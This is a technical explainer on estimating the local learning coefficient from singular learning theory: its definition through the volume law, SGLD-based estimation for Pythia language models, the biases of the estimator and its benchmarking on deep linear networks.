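# Estimating local learning coefficients for billion-parameter language models

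## What is the local learning coefficient?

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how tightly data constrain the weights of a neural network. It comes from singular learning theory, the branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models, including neural networks, in which many parameter settings produce the same predictions. Since 2023, researchers have estimated the LLC for image classifiers and language models, often to track how a network changes during training.

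A network computes its output from its input and its weights, a long list of adjustable numbers. A language model's input is text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and its output is a probability for every possible next token. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Training starts from random weights and lowers the loss by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a variant. At each step, the algorithm takes a small batch of text and changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch fastest. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one of these steps.

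Different weights can give identical predictions. For example, a network with two weights, a and b, might output a·b·x for an input x. Only the product of the weights matters, so doubling a and halving b changes nothing. If the loss is lowest when ab = 1, the best settings form a curve in the plane of a and b. A large network has many weights that can be changed together in this way, and others that hardly affect the output. This freedom to move the weights with little or no change in loss is called degeneracy, and the LLC measures how much of it there is around a particular setting of the weights.

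### The volume law

Start from a setting w* at a local minimum of the loss, where "loss" means the average over the whole distribution the data come from. Draw a small ball around w* and choose a tolerance ε. Some settings in the ball have a loss within ε of the minimum, and they fill a certain volume V(ε). As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks too. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapt a theorem of Watanabe's to define the coefficient by the rate:

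V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)  as ε → 0

Here λ is the LLC, c is a constant, and m is the multiplicity, a positive whole number that equals 1 in the simplest cases. When λ is low, the volume shrinks slowly, so the weights have more freedom.

With a single weight and an excess loss of w², the settings within tolerance run from −√ε to √ε, so their volume is a length, 2√ε. This length is 0.2 at ε = 0.01 and 0.02 at ε = 0.0001. Cutting the tolerance by a factor of 100 shrinks the volume by a factor of 100^(1/2) = 10, so λ = 1/2. If the excess loss is w⁴ instead, the length is 2ε^(1/4), and the same cut in tolerance shrinks it only about threefold, from 0.63 to 0.2, so λ = 1/4. The table adds some cases with two weights, each between −1 and 1.

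| Excess loss | λ | m | Shrinkage of the volume as ε falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1/2 | 1 | 10-fold |
| w⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 3.2-fold |
| u² + v² | 1 | 1 | 100-fold |
| (u + v)² | 1/2 | 1 | about 10-fold |
| u²v² | 1/2 | 2 | about 6-fold |

The contributions of independent directions to λ add up. Each direction along which the loss rises quadratically contributes 1/2, so λ = d/2 when the data determine all d weights. A quartic direction contributes 1/4, and an unused weight contributes nothing. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) uses the loss (u + v)² as its illustration, which has two weights but only one constraint. Raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the low-loss region is a strip and λ is 1/2.

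*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) works through the example in the last row, which is the two-weight network from above when the right answer is always zero. Either weight can then be zero while the other takes any value, so the best settings form two crossing lines. The low-loss region bulges where they cross, and this bulge produces the logarithm in the volume law. When the data required ab = 1, the same network had a smooth curve of solutions, with λ = 1/2 and no logarithm. The geometry therefore depends on the data as well as the architecture.

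Curvature changes the constant c but not the exponent λ. For example, a loss of 100w² has a narrower valley than w², with a low-loss interval ten times shorter at every tolerance ε, but both intervals shrink tenfold when ε falls a hundredfold. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) advise against picturing a low λ as a broad valley. Lau and colleagues prove more generally that no smooth, invertible change of coordinates on the weights can alter λ.

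The LLC, λ, can also be interpreted in bits. Specifying the weights closely enough to halve an already small excess loss takes about λ more bits. This makes the LLC a measure of complexity, but only relative to an architecture. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a one-weight model that blends a simple function and a random lookup table, with w⁸ as the blending factor. The simple function has an LLC of 1/2 and the lookup table only 1/16, because in this model far more values of the weight nearly reproduce the table.

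Researchers can't compute the limit ε → 0 directly for a large language model, so they estimate the coefficient from the average loss of weight settings sampled near a checkpoint. This estimate can differ from the true coefficient.

### How the balance between loss and degeneracy shifts

The coefficient matters in Bayesian statistics because it helps determine which solutions gain the most probability as data accumulate. A Bayesian learner spreads probability over all settings of the weights. After n examples, the probability of each setting (the posterior) is proportional to its initial probability times the probability it gave to the data. A region of weight space can therefore hold a large share of the posterior because its settings fit the data well or because there are many of them.

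The free energy F of a region combines the two. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the region's settings, weighted by their initial shares, give to the data, so the region with the lowest free energy has the largest share, and a gap of G between two regions means odds of e^G. Watanabe's formula says that for large n

F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the loss at the region's best point. The formula leaves out a term in log log n and another that stays bounded. The second term follows from the volume law. After n examples, a setting stays competitive only if its excess loss is around 1/n or less. Such settings fill a volume of about (1/n)^λ, and minus the logarithm of that is λ log n. In classical statistics, where λ = d/2, the same term is the familiar penalty of half a log n per parameter. The coefficient also sets how well a Bayesian learner predicts new data: as Levine explains,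 the expected error is about λ/n when the model can represent the truth exactly.

In an invented example, solution A has loss 0.50 and λ = 10, and solution B has loss 0.49 and λ = 20. With 1,000 examples, their free energies are about 569 and 628, so nearly all the posterior mass is on A, although A fits slightly worse. With 20,000 examples, they are about 10,099 and 9,998, and nearly all the mass is on B. The free energies are equal near n = 9,118, and the switch there is abrupt. If the neglected terms are equal, the odds go from roughly 85 to 1 for A to 85 to 1 for B within about 1,000 examples around that point. This happens because the loss term grows in proportion to n and the degeneracy term only with its logarithm, so B's better fit eventually outweighs A's larger volume.

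Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, found such a switch in a real but tiny network that compresses six inputs into two hidden dimensions and then reconstructs them. Its good solutions arrange the weights as regular polygons. The pentagon has loss 0.06874 and λ = 7, and the hexagon has loss 0.04819 and λ = 8.5. The free-energy formula predicted the switch from pentagon to hexagon near n = 600, and samples from the posterior showed it between 600 and 700.

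### From Bayesian learning to gradient training

If learning is a series of such switches, it should proceed in stages, with long stretches at one kind of solution and short transitions to another with lower loss and higher λ. This is why people look for steps in LLC curves. But the theorem concerns a posterior over all weight settings as the number of examples grows. Gradient training moves a single setting step by step, and may not reach the region where the posterior is concentrated. Levine calls it a central open question whether the geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent finds.

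There are reasons to hope that transitions in SGD training are connected to transitions in the Bayesian posterior. Under some conditions, noisy SGD behaves approximately like a sampler from a posterior. In Chen and colleagues' toy network, SGD runs also paused at the same polygons that dominated the posterior, and each drop in loss came with a rise in the estimated LLC. But Chen and colleagues never saw SGD go from the pentagon to the hexagon, the clearest switch in the Bayesian case, and they state that there is no necessary relation between the two kinds of transition. High barriers may separate two regions, and SGD has to cross them to get from one to the other, while the posterior does not. They propose the weaker hypothesis that every transition in training has a Bayesian counterpart between the same two solutions. Their analysis supported this for most of the transitions they observed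 and was inconclusive for two.

Sample size also differs from training time. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) make this point about grokking in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. A grokking network first memorises its training examples and begins to generalise only much later. Because n stays constant throughout, the network cannot have passed a critical sample size. In their account, the LLC ranks the competing solutions, and the optimiser's dynamics determine when the network moves between them. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) tested whether free-energy differences predict the time to a transition in two small systems, and found no consistent answer.

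Most checkpoints are also not local minima, so strictly speaking the coefficient is undefined there. Hoogland and colleagues get stable estimates anyway and regard the reason as an open problem. For gradient training, the claim that LLC curves mark stages of learning is therefore a hypothesis that needs support from measurements.

### Plateaus, transitions and drift

A plateau is a stretch of training in which the LLC estimate stays nearly constant. A transition is a stretch of marked change between two plateaus. In smooth drift, the estimate rises or falls, perhaps a long way, but no particular step marks where one stage ends and another begins. Only plateaus and transitions would support dividing training into stages.

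To tell them apart, Hoogland and colleagues smooth the curve, compute its slope against the logarithm of the training step, and place a stage boundary where the slope is close to zero. They note that the result depends on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the threshold for "close to zero", and whether time is on an ordinary or a logarithmic scale. The choice of scale can matter a great deal. If an estimate rises by the same amount each time the step number doubles, it forms a straight line on a logarithmic axis, which is pure drift, but on an ordinary axis it climbs steeply and then flattens into what looks like a plateau.

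### The Pythia models

Studying LLC curves at scale requires large models with many saved checkpoints, which most developers do not publish. The main exception is Pythia, a family of open language models that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues built for research on training (*Pythia*, 2023). The original release has eight sizes: 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and 1, 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion. A 14-million-parameter model was added later, and *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) uses all of its checkpoints. Biderman and colleagues trained each of the eight sizes twice, once on the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text, and once on a copy with near-duplicates removed. Within each of these two sets, every model was trained on the same data in the same order.

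The 1-billion-parameter model has 805,736,448 weights outside the tables that translate between tokens and the model's internal vectors. If the data fully determined every one of these weights, they alone would give an LLC of about 403 million. Degeneracy makes the true value lower, but nobody can calculate exactly how much lower for a network like this.

Each model was trained for 143,000 steps of 2,097,152 tokens, about 300 billion tokens in all, and has 154 public checkpoints. Eleven are at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, and the other 143 are at every thousandth step from 1,000 to 143,000. This spacing is very uneven on a logarithmic scale. The last doubling of training time contains 72 checkpoints, while the doubling from step 1,000 to step 2,000 has only its two endpoints. A transition that began and ended between those two checkpoints would look like a single jump,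 and a brief plateau there would be missed.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) estimated LLCs for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and Ji and colleagues measured the local geometry of Pythia-1B's components at all 154 checkpoints. The checkpoint files need checking before LLCs are estimated, because some contain the same weights. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) compared the weights of 23 Pythia checkpoints and found that the 2.8-billion-parameter model's files for steps 16,000, 64,000 and 143,000 load identical parameters. LLC estimates from those three files would differ only by sampling noise, whatever the model had learned between those steps.

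## How is the coefficient estimated by sampling?

The exponent λ can be calculated from the volume V(ε) at several tolerances, but in a large network these volumes are too small to measure by random sampling. With two weights, one can scatter random settings in a small ball around the checkpoint and count those with a loss within ε of the minimum. In a large network, almost every random setting has a higher loss. If λ is 1,000, halving the tolerance shrinks the volume by a factor of 2^1000, or about 10^301, so no feasible number of draws would land in the smaller region.

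The only known exact method for calculating the LLC uses resolution of singularities, a construction from algebraic geometry that is intractable in general, as Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local*. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) presents a way to estimate local volume from a small number of samples. But the LLC is only the exponent in the volume law, and the volume at one threshold also depends on the constant c. Most researchers therefore estimate the LLC from the average loss of sampled weights.

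### From volume to average loss

The sampler draws weight settings with probability proportional to e^(−nβK), where K is a setting's excess loss, n is the number of examples and β is the inverse temperature. A larger nβ makes the draws favour low loss more strongly. At β = 1 the draws come from the ordinary Bayesian posterior if all settings start out equally probable, and a smaller β lets them spread further.

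If the volume of settings with excess loss below K grows as K^λ, then the volume with excess loss close to K grows as K^(λ−1). The excess loss of a random draw therefore has a probability density proportional to K^(λ−1) e^(−nβK). This is a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying the average excess loss by nβ gives λ without the need to measure a volume.

The one-weight examples confirm this. If the excess loss is w², the draws follow a bell curve with variance 1/(2nβ). The average of w² is then 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. For w⁴, the same calculation gives 1/4.

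*A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) derives this result from the free energy F. If we knew F, we could solve F ≈ nL + λ log n for λ. But F is the logarithm of an average over all weight settings, which is as hard to compute as the volume. Watanabe therefore multiplies the loss by β and varies β from 0 to 1. The free energy then goes from 0 to F, and its slope at each β is the average total loss, nL, of settings drawn at that β. By the mean value theorem, the slope equals F exactly at some β between 0 and 1.

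Watanabe proved that this β approaches 1/log n as n grows. The average total loss at inverse temperature β is about nL + λ/β, where L is the lowest loss, which matches the formula for F when β = 1/log n. For a million examples, β is about 0.072 and nβ is about 72,000. The average total loss at β = 1/log n is called the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion, or WBIC.

### Keeping the draws near the checkpoint

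Watanabe's average covers the whole weight space. To compute it for a large network, a sampler would have to find the best settings anywhere in that space, which *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) describes as far harder than sampling around one known solution. Lau and colleagues wanted the average over a small ball around the checkpoint w*. Since a hard boundary makes sampling difficult, they replaced the ball with a pull towards w* that strengthens with distance. The resulting distribution is the localized posterior:

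p(w) ∝ exp( −nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖² )

L(w) is now the average loss over the n examples, ‖w − w*‖ is the distance from the checkpoint, and γ is the localization strength. If the loss doesn't depend on a weight at all, the draws for that weight have a standard deviation of 1/√γ, which is 1 at γ = 1 and about 0.06 at γ = 300. The LLC estimate is

λ̂ = nβ ( E[L(w)] − L(w*) )

where E[L(w)] is the average loss over draws from the localized posterior.

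The theory behind this last step is incomplete. Lau and colleagues show that Watanabe's expansion also holds for the distribution with the Gaussian pull, with some coefficient in place of λ. They conjecture that this coefficient equals the LLC under suitable conditions on γ.

The temperature is a second departure from the theory. Watanabe's theorem also holds if β is a constant multiple of 1/log n. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) reports that researchers often choose other temperatures because the sampler behaves better. For the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, it gives nβ = 10 and γ = 300. Watanabe's rule gives nβ = 10 for a dataset of only about 36 examples. His theorem concerns the limit in which nβ grows without bound, so it guarantees little at a fixed value of 10.

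A small nβ also limits how large the estimate can be. With the loss averaged per token, an estimate of 50 at nβ = 10 means the sampled weights have an average loss 5 higher than the checkpoint's. Guessing uniformly among Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens gives a loss of only 10.8, so an estimate at this setting can't come close to the hundreds of millions that a full count of constrained weights might reach. Such estimates are useful mainly for comparing checkpoints or models sampled in the same way.

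### The sampler

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) draws from the localized posterior approximately. It changes the weights at each step by

Δw = (s/2) · [ −nβ ∇L_B(w) + γ(w* − w) ] + √s · z

- s is the step size.
- −nβ ∇L_B(w) pushes the weights downhill. The gradient ∇L_B comes from a minibatch B, a small random batch of examples, as in ordinary training.
- γ(w* − w) pulls the weights back towards the checkpoint.
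- √s · z is random noise, with an independent standard normal number in z for every weight.

Without the noise, the weights would settle at a low point. The noise keeps moving them away from it, and is scaled relative to the other two terms so that, with very small steps and exact gradients, the long-run distribution of the weights would be the localized posterior. A traditional sampler would compute each gradient on the entire dataset and accept or reject each move to correct the error from the finite step size. SGLD does neither, so each step takes about as much compute as a training step.

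The whole procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the checkpoint's loss, L(w*).
2. Start a chain (one run of the sampler) at w*.
3. Pick a minibatch, record its loss at the current weights, and compute its gradient.
4. Apply the update, and go back to step 3 until the chain reaches its planned length.
5. Discard the burn-in, the early part of the chain in which the loss is still climbing from its starting value.
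6. Average the remaining minibatch losses. With several chains, average over all of them.
7. Subtract L(w*) and multiply by nβ.

The sampler already computes the minibatch loss to get the gradient, so recording it takes no extra computation. Burn-in discards the early draws, which would make the estimate too low because the chain starts at an unusually good setting. In their tests on deep linear networks, Lau and colleagues discarded the first 90% of each chain. Multiplying by nβ at the end magnifies any error in the checkpoint's loss, L(w*). An error of 0.001 shifts the estimate by 72 at nβ = 72,000, but by only 0.01 at nβ = 10.

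The step size s must be small enough to keep the chain stable in the direction where the loss curves most sharply, so the chain settles slowly in directions where the loss is flatter. Suppose the loss curves upward with curvature μ in some direction, so that moving a distance u adds ½μu² to the loss. Apart from the noise, each SGLD step then shrinks the displacement by a fraction s(nβμ + γ)/2. The chain becomes unstable in this direction if s exceeds 4/(nβμ + γ), and otherwise takes roughly 2/(s(nβμ + γ)) steps to settle.

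A chain may stop long before the weights reach their full spread in the flattest directions. For their largest deep linear networks, with about 100 million weights, Lau and colleagues used γ = 1 and 50,000 steps of size 2 × 10⁻⁸. In that many steps, the noise moves a weight by about 0.03 in a flat direction, whereas the pull toward the starting point, set by γ, would by itself allow a standard deviation of 1. The draws therefore stayed near the starting point much more because the chain was short than because of γ.

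No existing proof guarantees that SGLD converges for such networks. The usual proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows far from the solution, and Hitchcock and Hoogland show that deep linear networks with two or more layers violate it. The evidence that the sampler works therefore comes from tests against known coefficients.

### Adapting the step to each weight

Preconditioned SGLD gives every weight its own step size. In Hitchcock and Hoogland's implementation, which borrows its scaling from the optimizer RMSProp, the sampler keeps a running average v_i of the squared minibatch gradient g_i for each weight i. The weight's step size is then

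s_i = s / (√v_i + a)

where a is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The update for that weight becomes

Δw_i = −(s_i/2) · [ nβ g_i + γ(w_i − w*_i) ] + √s_i · z_i

If one weight's recent gradients are a hundred times smaller than another's, its step size is about a hundred times larger and its noise about ten times larger. The sampler can then explore the range of weights that barely affect the loss much sooner, while still taking small, stable steps in the weights that affect it strongly.

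Because s_i scales the two forces and the variance of the noise by the same factor, fixed step sizes would leave the target distribution unchanged and affect only how quickly the chain reaches it. But here the step sizes depend on recent gradients, and therefore on where the chain has been. An exact sampler with steps that vary across weight space needs an additional correction term, which this implementation omits. The method also adapts to individual weights, so it helps less when a steep direction combines many weights. Even so, it was the most effective of the five samplers that Hitchcock and Hoogland compared on networks with known coefficients.

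### What an estimate counts at a finite temperature

The estimator has an exact formula when the loss is quadratic. In a direction with curvature μ, the excess loss is ½μu², so the localized posterior is proportional to exp(−½(nβμ + γ)u²). This is a bell curve with variance 1/(nβμ + γ). The average excess loss is therefore ½μ/(nβμ + γ), and after multiplication by nβ the direction contributes

½ · nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

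The estimate is the sum of these contributions over all directions. Ji and colleagues give the same formula in different notation, and identify the estimate as half of what the physicist David MacKay called the effective number of well-determined parameters.

Every direction with positive curvature adds 1/2 to the true LLC, however slight the curvature. In the estimate, a direction adds almost 1/2 if its curvature is far above a threshold of γ/nβ, exactly 1/4 if it is at the threshold, and almost nothing if it is far below. With γ = 300, the threshold is 30 at nβ = 10 and 0.3 at nβ = 1,000.

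| Curvature μ | Contribution at nβ = 10 | Contribution at nβ = 1,000 | Contribution to the true LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 0.495 | 0.5 |
| 3,000 | 0.495 | 0.500 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.75 | 1.245 | 1.5 |

The estimate is thus a soft count of directions steeper than γ/nβ. A million directions with curvature 0.3 would add 500,000 to the true LLC, but only about 5,000 to an estimate at nβ = 10. If training doubled the curvature of those directions, their contribution to the estimate would almost double, but the true LLC would stay the same because it does not depend on curvature. A rising LLC estimate can therefore mean that the data constrain more directions, or that directions already constrained have become steeper.

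Directions flatter than quadratic distinguish the LLC from simpler measures based on curvature, but they are even harder to detect. A direction in which the loss rises as w⁴ should contribute 1/4 to the LLC. At nβ = 10 and γ = 300, the pull confines the draws so closely that the direction contributes about 0.0003. To bring the contribution near 1/4, nβ would have to be far above γ²/4, which is 22,500 here.

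Raising nβ or lowering γ makes the estimate include directions in which the loss rises more gently. However, a higher nβ requires smaller sampling steps, and a lower γ lets the chain drift farther from the trained weights. Cullen and colleagues also warn that if nβ is very low, the chain may cross into a neighbouring basin, and the estimate would no longer be local.

Chen and Murfet treat the inverse temperature β as a control on resolution. They break the patterns in text into modes, ordered by strength. The strong modes include common pairs of adjacent tokens, and the weak ones include rare pairs. They prove that, under certain conditions, removing the weakest modes from the data would hardly change the LLC estimate, and they argue that a higher β makes the estimate reflect rarer patterns. One condition is that the curvature stays below γ/nβ in every direction, so that the pull outweighs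 the loss. At their Pythia settings, this means a curvature below 30. They found no curvature measurements for large transformers, and they cite a figure of 150 for a small image network, so it is uncertain whether the theorem covers these models.

### Why an estimate can be negative

The true LLC is always positive, but the estimate is negative whenever the sampled weights have a lower average loss than the checkpoint. This can easily happen in the middle of training, when the optimizer is still lowering the loss.

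Suppose the loss falls by g per unit of distance in one direction, with no curvature. The draws then drift downhill until the pull balances the slope, at an average distance of nβg/γ from the checkpoint. Their average loss is nβg²/γ lower than the checkpoint's, so the direction contributes −(nβg)²/γ to the estimate. At nβ = 10 and γ = 300, a slope of 1 contributes −0.33 and a slope of 10 contributes −33. A direction that curves downward also contributes negatively. If its downward curvature exceeds γ/(nβ), the pull can't keep the chain near the checkpoint, and the weights move downhill until the loss turns upward again.

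Many upward-curving directions can hide such a slope. When the pull dominates everywhere, the estimate is approximately

λ̂ ≈ (nβ/γ) · ( ½ × total curvature − nβg² )

where the total curvature is the sum over all directions and g is the slope in the steepest direction. A large network has only one direction of steepest descent and may have a vast number of directions that curve upward. The estimate can then be positive, and quite stable, at a checkpoint that is far from any minimum. But what it measures in this case is mostly curvature. Raising γ shrinks both terms equally and doesn't change the sign, while lowering nβ favours a positive result.

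Hoogland and colleagues needed enough localization to get stable estimates throughout training. As another explanation for the stability, they suggest that the procedure may in effect measure the LLC of a different loss function, one with a stationary point at the checkpoint. Chen and Murfet propose the loss on only the patterns the model has already learned as a candidate for this function. They say this makes the stability more plausible but does not fully resolve the question.

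A negative estimate is also ambiguous. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) treats it as a sign that the starting point was not a minimum. Lau and colleagues warn that it can also happen at a true local minimum, if the chain escapes to a region with lower loss. They recommend smaller steps, shorter chains or a stronger pull towards the starting point, although smaller steps and shorter chains may leave the neighbourhood underexplored, and a stronger pull can outweigh the loss.

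Two changes to the estimator can prevent negative values. Watanabe showed that λ can also be calculated from the average losses at two temperatures, without using the checkpoint's loss. The average loss always falls as β rises, so with exact sampling this version can't be negative, although a slope at the checkpoint still distorts it. Ji and colleagues instead replace the loss with the divergence between the checkpoint's predictions and those of the altered model. This divergence is zero at the checkpoint and never negative, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum. The result describes how tightly the model's current predictions constrain its weights, whether or not those predictions fit the data.

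### Refined coefficients

The same procedure also works on part of a model or on one kind of data. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) calls the resulting estimates refined LLCs. For a weight-refined LLC, the sampler varies only the weights of one component, such as a single attention head (a unit that carries information between token positions), and holds all other weights at their checkpoint values. For a data-refined LLC, the sampler uses the loss on a chosen subset of the data, such as computer code. Combining the two restrictions measures how tightly one kind of data constrains one component.

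The refined LLCs of a model's components do not generally add up to the LLC of the whole model. For example, if the excess loss is (u + v)², the whole model has an LLC of 1/2. With v fixed, nothing can cancel a change in u, so u alone also has an LLC of 1/2. The same is true of v, so the two refined LLCs sum to 1.

Restricting the data makes the problem of the missing minimum worse. Weights that minimise the average loss over all text will rarely minimise the loss on code alone, because small changes could usually improve the predictions for code at the expense of other text. Even in a fully trained model, the loss on the chosen data may therefore still slope downhill, which lowers the estimate and can make it negative. Restricting the weights does not have this effect, because a minimum of the full loss is still a minimum when only some of the weights can move.

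## How accurate is the estimate where the true value is known?

Few neural networks have a known learning coefficient to check an estimate against. The exact method from algebraic geometry is hard to apply, partly because the singular points of learning models are not isolated, as *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) explains. Exact values or bounds are known for some shallow networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds for three-layer nonlinear networks, and *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an exact algorithm for models with two parameters. Deep linear networks are the only case with both an exact formula and millions of weights.

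### The formula for deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another, with no nonlinear step in between. It can compute only what a single matrix could, but many different settings of its weights compute the same function. For example, multiplying one layer by any invertible matrix and the next layer by the inverse leaves the output unchanged.

In 2024 the mathematician Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the lowest coefficient among all the weight settings that solve a given task. If the network has N layers of equal width h and must learn a matrix of rank r, the formula reduces to

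λ = rh − r²/2 + (N + 1)(h − r)²/(4N)

plus a correction of at most N/16. Take h = 100 and r = 50. A single layer has 10,000 weights and λ = 5,000, half the number of weights, as in classical statistics. Two layers have 20,000 weights and λ = 4,687.5. Ten layers have 100,000 weights, but λ is only 4,437.5. An estimator that merely tracked the number of weights would fail this test badly.

The formula gives the lowest coefficient among all solutions to a task, and other solutions can have higher ones. Suppose two 2×2 matrices must multiply to zero. The formula gives 1.5, which is correct if both matrices are zero. But if one of them is the identity, all four entries of the other must be zero, so the LLC is 2.

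### Tests up to 100 million weights

Lau and colleagues generated random linear networks in six size classes. They drew every weight from a standard normal distribution and reduced each layer's rank to a random value with probability one half. They used each network's outputs on random inputs as the correct answers, so the starting point w* had zero loss. They sampled using plain SGLD with β = 1/log n, γ = 1 and minibatches of 500 examples.

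| Weights (approx.) | Layers | Widths | Step size | Steps | Networks reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 93 |
| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 54 |

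The estimates followed the theoretical values closely across all six classes. Lau and colleagues plot the relative errors but do not tabulate them. The estimates were also accurate when they first trained each network with SGD for 50,000 steps and sampled around the trained weights, which is closer to how people use the estimator.

The evidence is weakest for the largest class. The table adds up to 545 networks, but Lau and colleagues report 600 runs, including failures, which they attribute to chains that diverged. These totals would fit 100 runs per class, with 46 lost among the largest networks. However, Lau and colleagues don't give failure counts per class, and they say that computing resources also limited the numbers. Chains diverge where the loss is steep, so the surviving runs probably over-represent networks that are easy to sample.

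The comparison values are also imperfect. Lau and colleagues sampled around a randomly chosen solution, whereas Aoyagi's formula gives the minimum over all solutions. They expected the difference to be small but did not know that it was. In the 2×2 example, a perfect estimate of 2 would count as a 33% error because the formula gives 1.5.

### The acceptance rate as a warning sign

Lau and colleagues found the step size to be the most important setting. The estimate is too low if the step size is too small for the chain to spread out fully, and too high if the step size is too large, even before the chain diverges. For a quadratic loss, the average excess loss along each direction is too large by a factor of 1/(1 − q), where q is the step size as a fraction of the largest stable one for that direction. The direction's contribution is therefore 11% too large at a tenth of the limit and twice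 as large as it should be at half the limit.

To detect this, they calculate how likely an older sampler, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), would have been to accept a given SGLD move. MALA decides by comparing the probability of the move with that of the reverse move. Lau and colleagues recommend an average between 0.9 and 0.95, and suggest calculating it on about one step in twenty to save time. A lower value calls for smaller steps. (Their printed advice has the two directions reversed, against their own account of what large steps do.)

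In the linear networks, the acceptance rate varied widely within each size class because Lau and colleagues tuned the step size only once per class. They warn that estimates with low acceptance rates may be poor. A high rate doesn't guarantee a good estimate, since a chain with tiny steps would have nearly every move accepted but barely leave its starting point. They therefore also recommend running the chain until the loss stops rising, and caution that the estimate can be far too low if the loss is still rising even slowly.

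They also ran MALA itself, with full-dataset gradients, on a network with two hidden layers of 20 ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. MALA and SGLD agreed for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, and SGLD was much faster on the large datasets. So minibatches did little harm here, but the test could not detect an error shared by both samplers because no exact value was available.

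### Which sampler works best?

Hitchcock and Hoogland used the linear networks to benchmark five samplers. Besides plain SGLD and preconditioned SGLD, they tested AdamSGLD, which also averages recent gradients, and two methods that give the weights momentum, stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC) and the stochastic gradient Nosé–Hoover thermostat (SGNHT). Each experiment used 100 networks, and each estimate used one chain of 50,000 steps.

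They also corrected the comparison values. For their main tests, they constructed only the most degenerate solutions, which they call special parameters, where Aoyagi's formula gives the exact LLC. These tests covered four size classes, from 100,000 to 100 million weights. For other solutions, called generic parameters, they calculated the LLC with newer results on the geometry of linear networks. That calculation quickly becomes infeasible as networks grow, so these networks had at most 12,500 weights.

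At special parameters in the larger networks, preconditioned SGLD and AdamSGLD did best. All five samplers reached an average error near zero at some step size, but these two did so over a wider range of step sizes and with less scatter. Plain SGLD was accurate on average only at step sizes where a significant fraction of its runs diverged. The two leading samplers' advantage was clear at 10 million weights, narrower at 100 million, and uncertain at 100,000. The margins are shown only in plots, without summary numbers.

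Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer preconditioned SGLD to AdamSGLD because its failures are easier to notice. Above a certain step size, preconditioned SGLD's loss spikes and its estimates jump orders of magnitude above the theoretical maximum, which is half the number of weights. AdamSGLD's estimates get worse gradually, so a user who doesn't know the true value might not notice.

The small networks gave a different ranking. Preconditioned SGLD and AdamSGLD systematically overestimated the LLC at generic parameters, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation. Plain SGLD did well at generic parameters but underestimated the LLC at special ones, and larger steps mostly produced more failed runs. SGHMC and SGNHT performed best across both kinds of parameter. Nobody knows whether this ranking persists in large networks, or whether a trained language model's parameters are more like the generic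 or the special ones. Hitchcock and Hoogland also chose each sampler's step size by comparing its estimates with the true LLC, which is impossible for a language model.

For tracking training, the order of the estimates matters more than their absolute values, so Hitchcock and Hoogland counted how often the order of two networks' estimates matched the order of their true LLCs. Preconditioned SGLD and AdamSGLD again did well over the widest range of step sizes. With these two samplers, the order became reliable at smaller step sizes than the values did. This suggests that a chain too short to give an accurate value can still rank networks correctly.

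But these rankings are fairly easy. In the 100-million class, widths range from 500 to 3,000, which changes λ by a factor of 36, while depth and rank together change it by less than a factor of two. Sorting the networks by width alone would put most pairs in the right order. Successive checkpoints of one language model have the same architecture, and their λ values may differ by only a few percent.

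### Rescaling a ReLU network

The true LLC does not depend on how the weights are scaled, so an estimate should not either. In a ReLU network, dividing the weights into a layer by α and multiplying the weights out of it by α leaves every output unchanged but can greatly change the curvature of the loss. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* varied α over eight orders of magnitude in a small network, and the estimate stayed constant within its statistical error.

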